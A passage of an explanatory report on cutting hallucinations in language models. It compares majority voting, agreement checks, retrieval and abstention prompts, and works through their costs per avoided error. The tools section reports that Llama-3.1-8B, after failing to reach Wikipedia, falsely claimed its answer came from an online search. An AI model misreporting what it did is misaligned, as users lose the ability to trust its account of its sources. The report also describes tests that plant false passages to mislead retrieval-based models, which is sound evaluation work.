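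Search snippets gave the most right answers, and the agreement check gave by far the fewest wrong ones. With no penalty for wrong answers, search scores best. At a penalty of L = 1 the agreement check is slightly ahead, and at L = 3 it is the only method with a positive score. The verification question used as many calls as the agreement check but gave fewer right answers and more wrong ones.

Raising the temperature has much the same effect as requiring more agreement in the agreement check, because it makes the samples disagree more often. At a temperature of 0.2, the model answered 82 of every 100 questions and got 25 wrong, while at 0.8 it answered 57 and got 10 wrong.

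On MMLU, neither voting nor debate made a clear difference. Asking the model to criticise its answer and try again lowered accuracy, from 66.7% to 64.0% at the lowest temperature. The model often just adopted the verdict in the criticism.

Tools lowered accuracy on all three tests. For this part, Barkley and van der Merwe used Llama-3.1-8B and gave it Wikipedia, a search engine and a Python interpreter. When the model could call these tools repeatedly, its accuracy fell from 83.5% to 60.2% on mathematics, from 67.7% to 60.2% on trivia and from 67.0% to 61.9% on MMLU. In one example, a question about a seaweed that grows to 100 metres, the model tried to reach Wikipedia through the Python interpreter and got an error message. It then answered "Kelp", which may well be right, but its response falsely stated that the answer had been found online.

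An agent whose only tool was a search engine scored 66.6% on trivia, about the same as the model without tools. Yet accuracy improved when a program searched for the user's question and pasted the resulting snippets into the prompt. Although the two tests used slightly different models, the likely explanation is that the small model could read search results but couldn't manage the search itself.

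### What newer models change

The finding about tools is the most outdated. In the more recent tests by Kale and Braintrust, search raised the accuracy of every model, even when the models wrote their own queries. Current agents also cope better when a search doesn't find the answer. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the supporting passages for 400 questions in each of three datasets. On average, an agent with an ordinary mix of keyword and embedding search declined to answer 77% of these questions and answered 13% wrongly. An agent that searched for passages containing specific words declined 83% and answered 8% wrongly.

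The researchers' explanation for that difference is useful when combining retrieval with permission to abstain. A search for exact words can return nothing, and repeated empty results give the model a sign that the evidence may not exist. An embedding search doesn't provide that sign because it always returns the nearest passages it has, however irrelevant they are.

The large gain from voting on school mathematics has mostly gone as well, as Oh and Lee's results for Llama 3.3 70B showed.

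The agreement check has given more consistent results. On trivia, it prevented 30 wrong answers per 100 questions from Llama-3-8B but lost 13 right ones. Kalai and colleagues found that it prevented 32 wrong answers and lost 13 right ones with Grok 4 on the much harder SimpleQA questions, using two samples instead of five.

### Voting over searches and answers

*Mitigating Hallucination on Hallucination in RAG via Ensemble Voting* (Xie and Sun, 2026) combines voting with retrieval in a system called VOTE-RAG. Three copies of Llama-3.1-8B each write a search query for the question. The system retrieves three paragraphs per query and pools them. Three copies then each answer from the whole pool, and the system returns the majority answer. The query stage involves no vote, since the system uses every query.

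The table compares it with plain retrieval, which makes one search and gives one answer. Each set has 500 questions.

| Question set | Plain retrieval | VOTE-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38.2% | 37.2% |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 61.1% |
| PopQA | 37.6% | 38.9% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 14.8% | 28.6% |
| HotpotQA | 25.8% | 29.8% |
| StrategyQA | 62.6% | 61.6% |

Only the gain on 2WikiMultihopQA is clearly too large to be chance. The four-point gain on HotpotQA may be real, and the other four differences are small enough to be chance. 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA both contain questions that need facts from several articles.

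That pattern suggests that most of the gain came from the extra searches. A question about the birthplace of a film's director requires one article on the film and another on the director, and three queries are more likely than one to find both. They also supply up to nine paragraphs instead of three. IRCoT, an older method that alternates reasoning with searching and takes no vote, reached 22.8% on 2WikiMultihopQA. The comparison with plain retrieval changes both the searching and the answering, so it can't show how much the vote contributed.

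Xie and Sun overstate their results when they call simple voting "superior" to more complex frameworks. A rival debate-based system scored higher on three of the six datasets and led by almost eight points on StrategyQA. Increasing the number of copies in VOTE-RAG from three to seven raised accuracy slightly, from 61.1% to 63.2% on TriviaQA and from 29.8% to 30.7% on HotpotQA.

### Why voting can't correct a false passage that every sample reads

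VOTE-RAG's voters all read the same text. If that text contains a convincing false statement, it misleads them all toward the same false answer, and the vote returns that answer, as it does any error that most samples share.

Suppose that a fifth of searches return a false passage, and that the model's answer always follows the passage. A single answer is then wrong 20% of the time. If five samples share one search, their majority vote is also wrong 20% of the time, because all five get the same passage. If each sample runs its own search and the searches fail independently, the vote is wrong only when at least three of the five searches return a false passage, which happens about 6% of the time.

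If the results of three searches are pooled, a false passage from any of them reaches every voter. The chance that at least one search returns a false passage is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The pool will usually contain true passages too, so the outcome depends on how the model handles the contradiction.

Two other systems give the samples different evidence. *Efficient Test-Time Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) divides the retrieved documents into subsets and has the model answer from each before voting. *CQC-RAG* (2026) rewrites the question several ways and compares the resulting answers. According to the paper, repeated sampling over one set of search results can make a wrong answer look reliable. Neither design makes the searches independent. If several websites have copied the same mistake, different queries will find different copies of it.

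Running a new search for each version of the question might also help an agreement check, which can only catch errors that vary. When Ganesh and colleagues added retrieval to their older models, errors became rarer overall. Many of the stable errors that remained began to vary with the wording, because the search returned different documents for different phrasings. The researchers present this as a drawback of retrieval, and it is one for someone who wants consistent answers. But a check that rephrases the question and searches again each time may catch errors that it would have missed without retrieval. They did not test this, and the same instability could cause the check to withhold some right answers.

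### Permission to abstain and false passages

A warning prompt addresses a different weakness of retrieval. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three small models (Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, pairing each question with different sets of five passages. In one set, no passage contained the answer. In another, Setiawan replaced the right answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one and added four passages with no answer.

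When the answer was missing, models with permission to abstain answered at most 1% of the questions. With the altered passage, they answered 41.6% on average, compared with 58.2% without permission. Of the answers they gave with permission, 63% repeated the planted error. Telling the models to reason step by step about whether the passages were sufficient lowered the share of questions answered only to 37.8%.

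The instruction was to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. A planted false passage does contain enough information to answer, so a model can follow the instruction and still give the false answer.

Setiawan also compared the model's answer from the passages with its closed-book answer, and withheld the answer if the two differed and the model was reasonably confident in both. This reduced the share of misleading questions that were answered from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also withheld half of the right answers that the models had given from good passages. A variant that used an entailment classifier to look for contradictions let through answers to 14.0% of the misleading questions and withheld 31% of the right answers from good passages.

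Many right answers were lost because the models' memory usually disagreed with true passages too. Without passages, the models answered only 12% of these questions correctly. A stronger model would lose fewer right answers on old facts, but its memory would be just as unhelpful for facts that are new or private, which are the main reason to use retrieval. For example, if a pump firm extends its warranty from 12 months to 18, a conflict with the model's memory doesn't show whether the document is wrong or the memory is out of date.

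Retrieval and permission to abstain work well together when evidence is missing, because retrieval supplies facts and permission lets the model decline questions for which it has none. But the combination also loses some correct answers on answerable questions. With good passages, permission lowered the share of questions that Setiawan's models answered from 92% to 79%, and almost half of the withdrawn answers had been right. Larger models do this too. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Qwen3-235B abstained on 12% of the questions that its passages could answer.

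### Putting an instruction, sampling and supplied text together

How much a second check helps depends on how many errors it catches that the first one misses. If each check withholds 60% of the wrong answers, 16% get past both when the checks act independently, but 40% do when both withhold the same ones. Each check also withholds some right answers, and these losses combine in the same way, so a second check that catches few new errors can easily do more harm than good.

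*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) comes closest to testing all three methods. The experiment had 50 items in five groups of ten: answerable questions, questions with no answer in the supplied text, questions with two contradictory sources, questions with related but useless text, and unanswerable questions with an instruction to answer confidently. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o answered them with an instruction to abstain, with an automatic gate, with both, and with neither.

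The gate averages three scores between 0 and 1: the agreement among three samples, the similarity between the answers to the original question and to a rephrased version, and the share of the answer's words that appear in the supplied text. It withholds the answer if the average is below 0.45. The next table shows how often each model answered when it should have abstained or, in one case, gave a wrong answer to an answerable question.

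| Model | Neither | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

Hintsanen concludes that controlling hallucinations well benefits from both mechanisms. In this test, though, the instruction alone did just as well on the two better models, and on GPT-3.5-turbo the gate prevented only one more error in 50. A separate test gives stronger evidence for the gate, because it shows that a program can enforce a rule that a weak model doesn't follow. Given 100 questions with no supplied text and an instruction to abstain, GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62, while the gate withheld all 100. That test counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one, so it measures whether the rule was followed and provides little evidence about accuracy.

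The gate performed worst on contradictory sources, where it let through seven of ten answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The models picked one source and gave its answer in at least two of the three samples. The answer's words appeared in the text, so the overlap figure also favoured accepting it. The instruction caught all ten. This fits Setiawan's results. A model that can see two sources disagree may abstain when told to, but a single false passage gives it no contradiction to detect. Retrieving a second, independent source could provide one.

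No published study appears to test a warning prompt, repeated sampling and retrieval on current models, both separately and in every combination. Hintsanen's test used models from 2024 or earlier and didn't compare answers to the same questions with and without supplied text. Kalai and colleagues used much stronger models but left out retrieval. A full test would need eight versions of the system, one for each combination of the three methods switched on or off. So far, the evidence on combinations comes from tests of pairs of methods, often on small models.

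The last table lists the measured effects. The rows come from different experiments, so effect sizes can't be compared across rows. Figures are per 100 questions unless the row gives percentages.

| Method | What it changes | Measured effect | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated penalty | Whether the model answers | GPT-5's net score rose from 5 to 18 (Kalai and colleagues) | The model still answers too often when penalties are high |
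| Majority vote | Which sampled answer the user gets | Llama-3-8B gained 9.5 right answers in mathematics and 1.6 in trivia (Barkley and van der Merwe) | An error that most samples share wins |
| Agreement check | Whether the user gets the answer | GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44 to 14 and its right ones from 49 to 42 (Kalai and colleagues) | Repeated errors pass |
| Retrieval | What the model reads | Llama-3-8B gained 5.8 right answers in trivia (Barkley and van der Merwe) | The search returns false or useless text |
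| Stated penalty and agreement check | Whether the model answers, then whether the user gets the answer | GPT-5's net score rose from 5 to 30 (Kalai and colleagues) | The gains overlap, and confident errors survive both |
| Retrieval and majority vote | What the samples read and which answer wins | Accuracy rose from 14.8% to 28.6% on one set of multi-step questions and barely changed on four of the other five sets (Xie and Sun) | Every sample reads the same false passage |
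| Retrieval and permission to abstain | What the model reads and whether it answers | Small models answered at most 1% of questions when the evidence was missing (Setiawan) | They answered 41.6% when one passage was false |
| Retrieval and a closed-book comparison | Whether the user gets an answer that conflicts with the model's memory | Answers to misleading questions fell from 41.6% to 13.3% (Setiawan) | It withholds right answers when the model's memory is wrong |

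## Choosing a method by type of error and by cost

A method is worth using if it costs less than the errors it prevents would have. The token cost is easy to calculate from the provider's prices, but it doesn't include the right answers lost to abstention or the hours people spend maintaining documents, which often cost more.

### A bill for 1,000 questions

Providers charge less for input tokens (the prompt) than for output tokens (the reply, including any reasoning the model does first). In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Pricing*.

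Suppose each prompt has 200 tokens and each reply has 500, including 100 for the visible answer. A thousand questions to GPT-6.2 Sol then cost $0.40 for input and $5.00 for output. The table adds the cost of each method to this baseline.

| Method | Added to each question | Cost per 1,000 questions | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | Nothing | $5.40 | None |
| Warning prompt | 100 input tokens | $5.60 | Almost none |
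| Search of the user's own documents | One file search and 2,000 input tokens | $11.90 | One search |
| Two-sample check | A second reply, and a judge that reads 500 tokens and writes 200 | $13.80 | One short call |
| Majority vote of five | Four more replies | $27.00 | Little, if the samples run in parallel |
| Web search | One search and 7,500 input tokens | $30.40 | One search and more text to read |

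The search fees are $2.50 per 1,000 file searches and $10 per 1,000 web searches. The 7,500 tokens are three average web pages, at Anthropic's estimate of 2,500 tokens each. A web search therefore costs slightly more than a vote of five, and most of that is for reading the pages.

Models that reason at length cost more. Kalai and colleagues paid about one cent per answer or verdict in their SimpleQA experiments, including grading. That is twice the cost of the plain question here, and they attribute the expense to the models' reasoning.

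Search fees also depend on how the provider counts searches. For Gemini 3 and newer models, Google offers 5,000 free searches a month and then charges $14 per 1,000. It counts every query the model sends, so a model that sends three queries per question would incur $42 in fees per 1,000 questions once the free searches run out.

Storing the documents costs almost nothing, since OpenAI charges $0.10 per gigabyte per day only after the first gigabyte, and a set of manuals in plain text is much smaller than a gigabyte. But someone also has to keep the documents up to date. If an employee who costs $50 an hour spends two hours a month replacing old versions, and the system answers 10,000 questions a month, the upkeep adds $10 per 1,000 questions, which nearly doubles the cost of searching the firm's own documents.

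### What each avoided error costs

Let c be the extra cost per question, e the share of questions the model gets wrong at the start, and r the share of those errors that the method removes. Each avoided error then costs

c / (e × r)

In the SimpleQA experiment, the two-sample check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44 to 14 per 100 questions and its right answers from 49 to 42. It used three calls per question instead of one, so avoiding 30 errors took 200 extra calls, or about 6.7 per error. It also lost 0.23 right answers per error avoided. With Claude Opus 4.5, the check removed only ten wrong answers per 100 questions, so each error avoided took 20 extra calls.

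Now suppose a model starts with only four wrong answers per 100, and the check still removes the same share of errors.

| | 44 wrong per 100 at the start | 4 wrong per 100 at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Errors avoided per 100 questions | 30 | 2.7 |
| Extra calls per error avoided | 6.7 | 73 |
| Extra spending per error avoided, at the prices above | 2.8 cents | 31 cents |
| Right answers lost per error avoided | 0.23 | 2.6 to 5.0 |

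The last figure is 2.6 if the check still loses seven right answers per 100 questions, and 5.0 if it loses one in seven right answers, as it did with GPT-5. A more accurate model may answer more consistently, so that the check loses fewer right answers. But its remaining errors may also be more stable, and the check would then catch fewer of them.

Even 31 cents is a low price for preventing a serious mistake, so the right answers lost to the check matter more than its cost. With 44 errors per 100, the check raises the penalised score if each wrong answer loses more than 0.23 points. With only four errors per 100, the penalty must be at least 2.6 points, and perhaps 5, for the check to be worthwhile.

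Similar estimates for the other methods use different models and questions, so only large differences are meaningful. The I-CALM prompt avoided about 32 wrong answers per 100 on PopQA but lost about nine right ones. If the prompt adds 100 input tokens per question, each avoided error costs less than a tenth of a cent, so it makes sense to test a prompt first. Web search cut GPT-5's wrong answers on SimpleQA by about 35 per 100. At one search per question, each avoided error would cost about seven cents, which is more than with the two-sample check, but search also added about 40 right answers.

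Voting is poor value when errors are already rare. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy was 98% with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. Going from one sample to three took about 170 extra calls per error avoided, and going from three to 15 took about 3,000.

The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 percentage points on HotpotQA, or one question out of 250, while using about 20 times as many tokens. Loo also reports that the model's accuracy on MATH-500 declined slightly beyond 15 samples, and concludes that extra samples can do harm. However, the test used too few questions to rule out chance, and a second model chose the most consistent answer instead of a program counting votes, which may have caused some of the decline.

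### Stopping once the samples agree

A vote of five can stop as soon as one answer has three votes, because the remaining samples can't change the winner. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 80% of the time, this takes 3.6 samples on average instead of five. An agreement check that requires five identical answers can stop at the first mismatch.

Adaptive consistency, a method from 2023, saves more samples by allowing a small risk of changing the winner. After each sample, a program counts the votes for the two leading answers, v₁ and v₂, and calculates the probability that the leader would stay ahead if sampling continued forever. This is the probability that θ, the leader's true share of these votes, is above one half. The program starts with every value of θ equally likely, so after the votes θ follows a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution. Sampling stops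 when the probability passes a chosen level.

If the first four samples agree, that probability is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If one sample disagrees, the leading answer needs six votes for the probability to reach 96%.

*Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared adaptive consistency with a full vote of 40 samples on five sets of mathematical and financial questions. Averaged over five models, adaptive consistency matched the full vote's accuracy of 84.6% with 7.2 samples. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) also took into account a confidence score for each answer. This cut the average number of calls from 16 to 6.7 and kept accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of the full vote. A user without access to logits could try the confidence that the model states, though it is often inflated.

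Saparkhan and colleagues then made the samples differ more. The model solves each problem once in words and once by writing a program, which a computer runs. If the two answers match, sampling stops. Otherwise it continues until an answer reached in words matches one from a program, or until one answer leads by a safe margin. This method took 4.3 samples on average and scored 85.4%, and 79% of the questions needed only two samples. Stopping when two solutions in words matched was less accurate.

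The method suits calculations rather than factual questions, since a program can't compute a fact such as someone's birthday. It also misses errors that come from misunderstanding the question. In some failures, both solutions treated the year a company broke even as its first profitable year, or misaligned the columns of a table.

All these rules predict how the vote would end, not whether the answer is true. Sampling stops soonest when the model repeats the same error every time. Stopping early also means drawing samples one after another, which is slower than drawing them in parallel. Drawing small groups in parallel is a compromise. Saparkhan and colleagues also tested a method that works in groups, and it used 9.1 samples on average with no loss of accuracy.

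### Sampling or searching only when in doubt

A program can also ask once and draw more samples only if the first answer looks doubtful. If a share p of questions gets the full N samples, and the first answer counts as one of them, the average number of calls per question is

1 + (N − 1)p

With N = 5 and p = 0.3, that is 2.2 calls instead of five.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, tested majority voting on mathematics problems with two very small models (0.5 and 1 billion parameters). Voting on every problem turned a correct first answer into a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of problems. Voting only when it helped would have been more accurate than always voting, at 23% to 30% of the cost. Their practical version of this kept about 98% of the accuracy and cut the cost by 36% to 79%, though the accuracy estimate is rough.

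That version uses token probabilities, so a black-box user would have to replace them with something like stated confidence. Yang and colleagues also found a pattern that is visible from the votes alone. In 80% to 90% of the cases where voting did harm, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. They did not test a rule for such narrow wins, and in some of them voting must have corrected a wrong first answer. A user could test whether keeping the first answer or abstaining works better in these cases.

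Selective searching follows the same logic. A program runs the two-sample check on every question and searches the web only when the samples disagree. At the prices above, 1,000 questions cost $13.80 for the checks plus $30.40 times the share that needs a search. Searching for every question costs $30.40, so the check saves money only if fewer than about 55% of questions need a search. If the program searches the user's own documents instead, the check costs more than the $11.90 it might save.

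Using "I don't know" as the trigger is cheaper. With a warning prompt, it costs $5.60 plus $30.40 times the share of questions on which the model abstains, or about $18 if that share is 40%. Neither trigger catches errors the model makes confidently and repeatedly. Kale also found that some models are much worse than others at judging when to search.

Checking with a cheaper model also saves money. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs a twentieth as much as Sonnet 5.5, so a second opinion from it adds only about 5% to the bill. Even a weaker second model can help. Using a cheaper model saves far more than the selective consultation that Xue and colleagues tested, when that consultation kept nearly all the benefit.

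### Caching and waiting

With prompt caching, the provider stores the part of a prompt that stays the same and charges less to read it again. The fixed text has to come first and the customer's question last.

If every prompt contains a 40,000-token manual, reading it 1,000 times with GPT-6.2 Sol costs $80 at full price. Reading it from the cache costs $4, plus $0.10 each time the program stores it again. With 20 such writes the total is about $6, so a busy service can supply the whole manual for roughly the same cost as file search and its passages, which add $6.50 to the bill.

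A service that gets few questions may lose money this way. The $0.10 write lasts 30 minutes, so a service that gets one question an hour would pay for a write every time, or $100 per 1,000 questions. OpenAI also offers 12-hour storage at twice the write price, which would suit that service better.

Caching hardly affects the cost of sampling answers to short questions, because most of the cost is for output. For work that can wait, batch processing makes any of the methods cheaper. Anthropic and Google both take 50% off requests submitted as a batch for later processing.

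### A procedure for choosing

1. Decide how many points a wrong answer should lose, then measure the model's right answers, wrong answers and abstentions with the plain prompt.
2. Try a prompt that gives credit for "I don't know". It costs so little that it only has to beat the plain prompt's penalised score.
3. Take ten samples of each question that still goes wrong, and look up whether the missing fact exists in a document the system could use.
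4. If the fact is private, recent or obscure, and a document has it, add retrieval. If the right text is already in the prompt, more searching won't help, and the model's reading needs checking instead.
5. If the errors are scattered and the right answer is the most frequent one, take a vote. If no answer is frequent, use an agreement check and abstain.
6. If the errors are stable, bring in evidence from outside the model: a document, a calculation by a program, or a different model that doesn't repeat the same errors.
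7. If a wrong answer would still cost too much, raise the level of certainty required and send more questions to a person.

After each change, the user should measure again, because the next method has fewer errors left to remove and so costs more per error avoided. The user can stop when avoiding another error would cost more than it is worth.

### A support assistant with a manual

The model doesn't have access to the pump firm's warranty terms or part numbers, so retrieval is the first method to use, with the same prompt and quotation check as in the earlier example.

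Voting would add little, since every sample is based on the same passages. The value of an agreement check depends mostly on staff time. Suppose the assistant gives four wrong answers per 100 questions, and each abstention sends the customer to an employee, which costs $4. A two-sample check would prevent about 2.7 wrong answers, but it would also send an employee seven to 14 customers whose questions the assistant had answered correctly. The extra calls would cost a little over a dollar and the extra staff time $39 to $66. The check therefore saves money only if a wrong answer costs the firm more than roughly $15 to $25.

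A wrong part number that leads to a returned parcel might cost that much, but a wrong opening time probably wouldn't. The firm could run the check only on questions about prices, safety and warranties.

### Figures from contracts

When the contract is already in the prompt, the risk is that the model picks the wrong figure from it. The prompt can ask for the amount, the sentence that contains it and the clause number, and allow "not stated" as an answer. A program can then check whether the sentence occurs in the contract and contains the amount.

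That check would pass a real figure from the wrong clause, or one that a later amendment replaced. Repeated samples may all contain the same mistake, so it is safer to have the model list every version of the figure with its date and have a program select the latest. A program should also do any arithmetic.

A second model can then read the contract independently. For contracts of 20,000 tokens with 500 tokens of output each, reading 1,000 contracts once costs $45 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $2.25 with Haiku 5.5. Batch processing halves both prices, so using both models costs about $24. Reading each contract five times with Sonnet would cost $225, or $112.50 in a batch, and the readings would still share Sonnet's stable errors. When the two models disagree, a person reads the clause. If mistakes are expensive, the person should also read a random sample of the contracts on which the models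 agree, to find errors they share.

### Open questions about obscure people

A model's wrong answers about little-known people often differ from one sample to the next, so checking whether samples agree suits these questions better than a majority vote. If the system has no access to search, the cheapest defence is a prompt that gives credit for answering "I don't know", and the next cheapest is the two-sample check.

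If search is available, it is usually better to search for every question than only for those on which the model abstains. With the check, GPT-5 abstained on 44% of SimpleQA questions. Searching only for those would cost about $27 per 1,000 questions at the prices above, against $30.40 for searching every time, and would miss the 14 wrong answers per 100 that passed the check. With questions about even less familiar people, the model would probably abstain more often and the saving would disappear.

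A search for an obscure person can easily return a page about someone else with the same name. The prompt can tell the model to accept a page only if it matches a second detail from the question, such as an occupation or a home town, and states the date. If no page does both, the system should abstain, even if the model can produce a date without the search.
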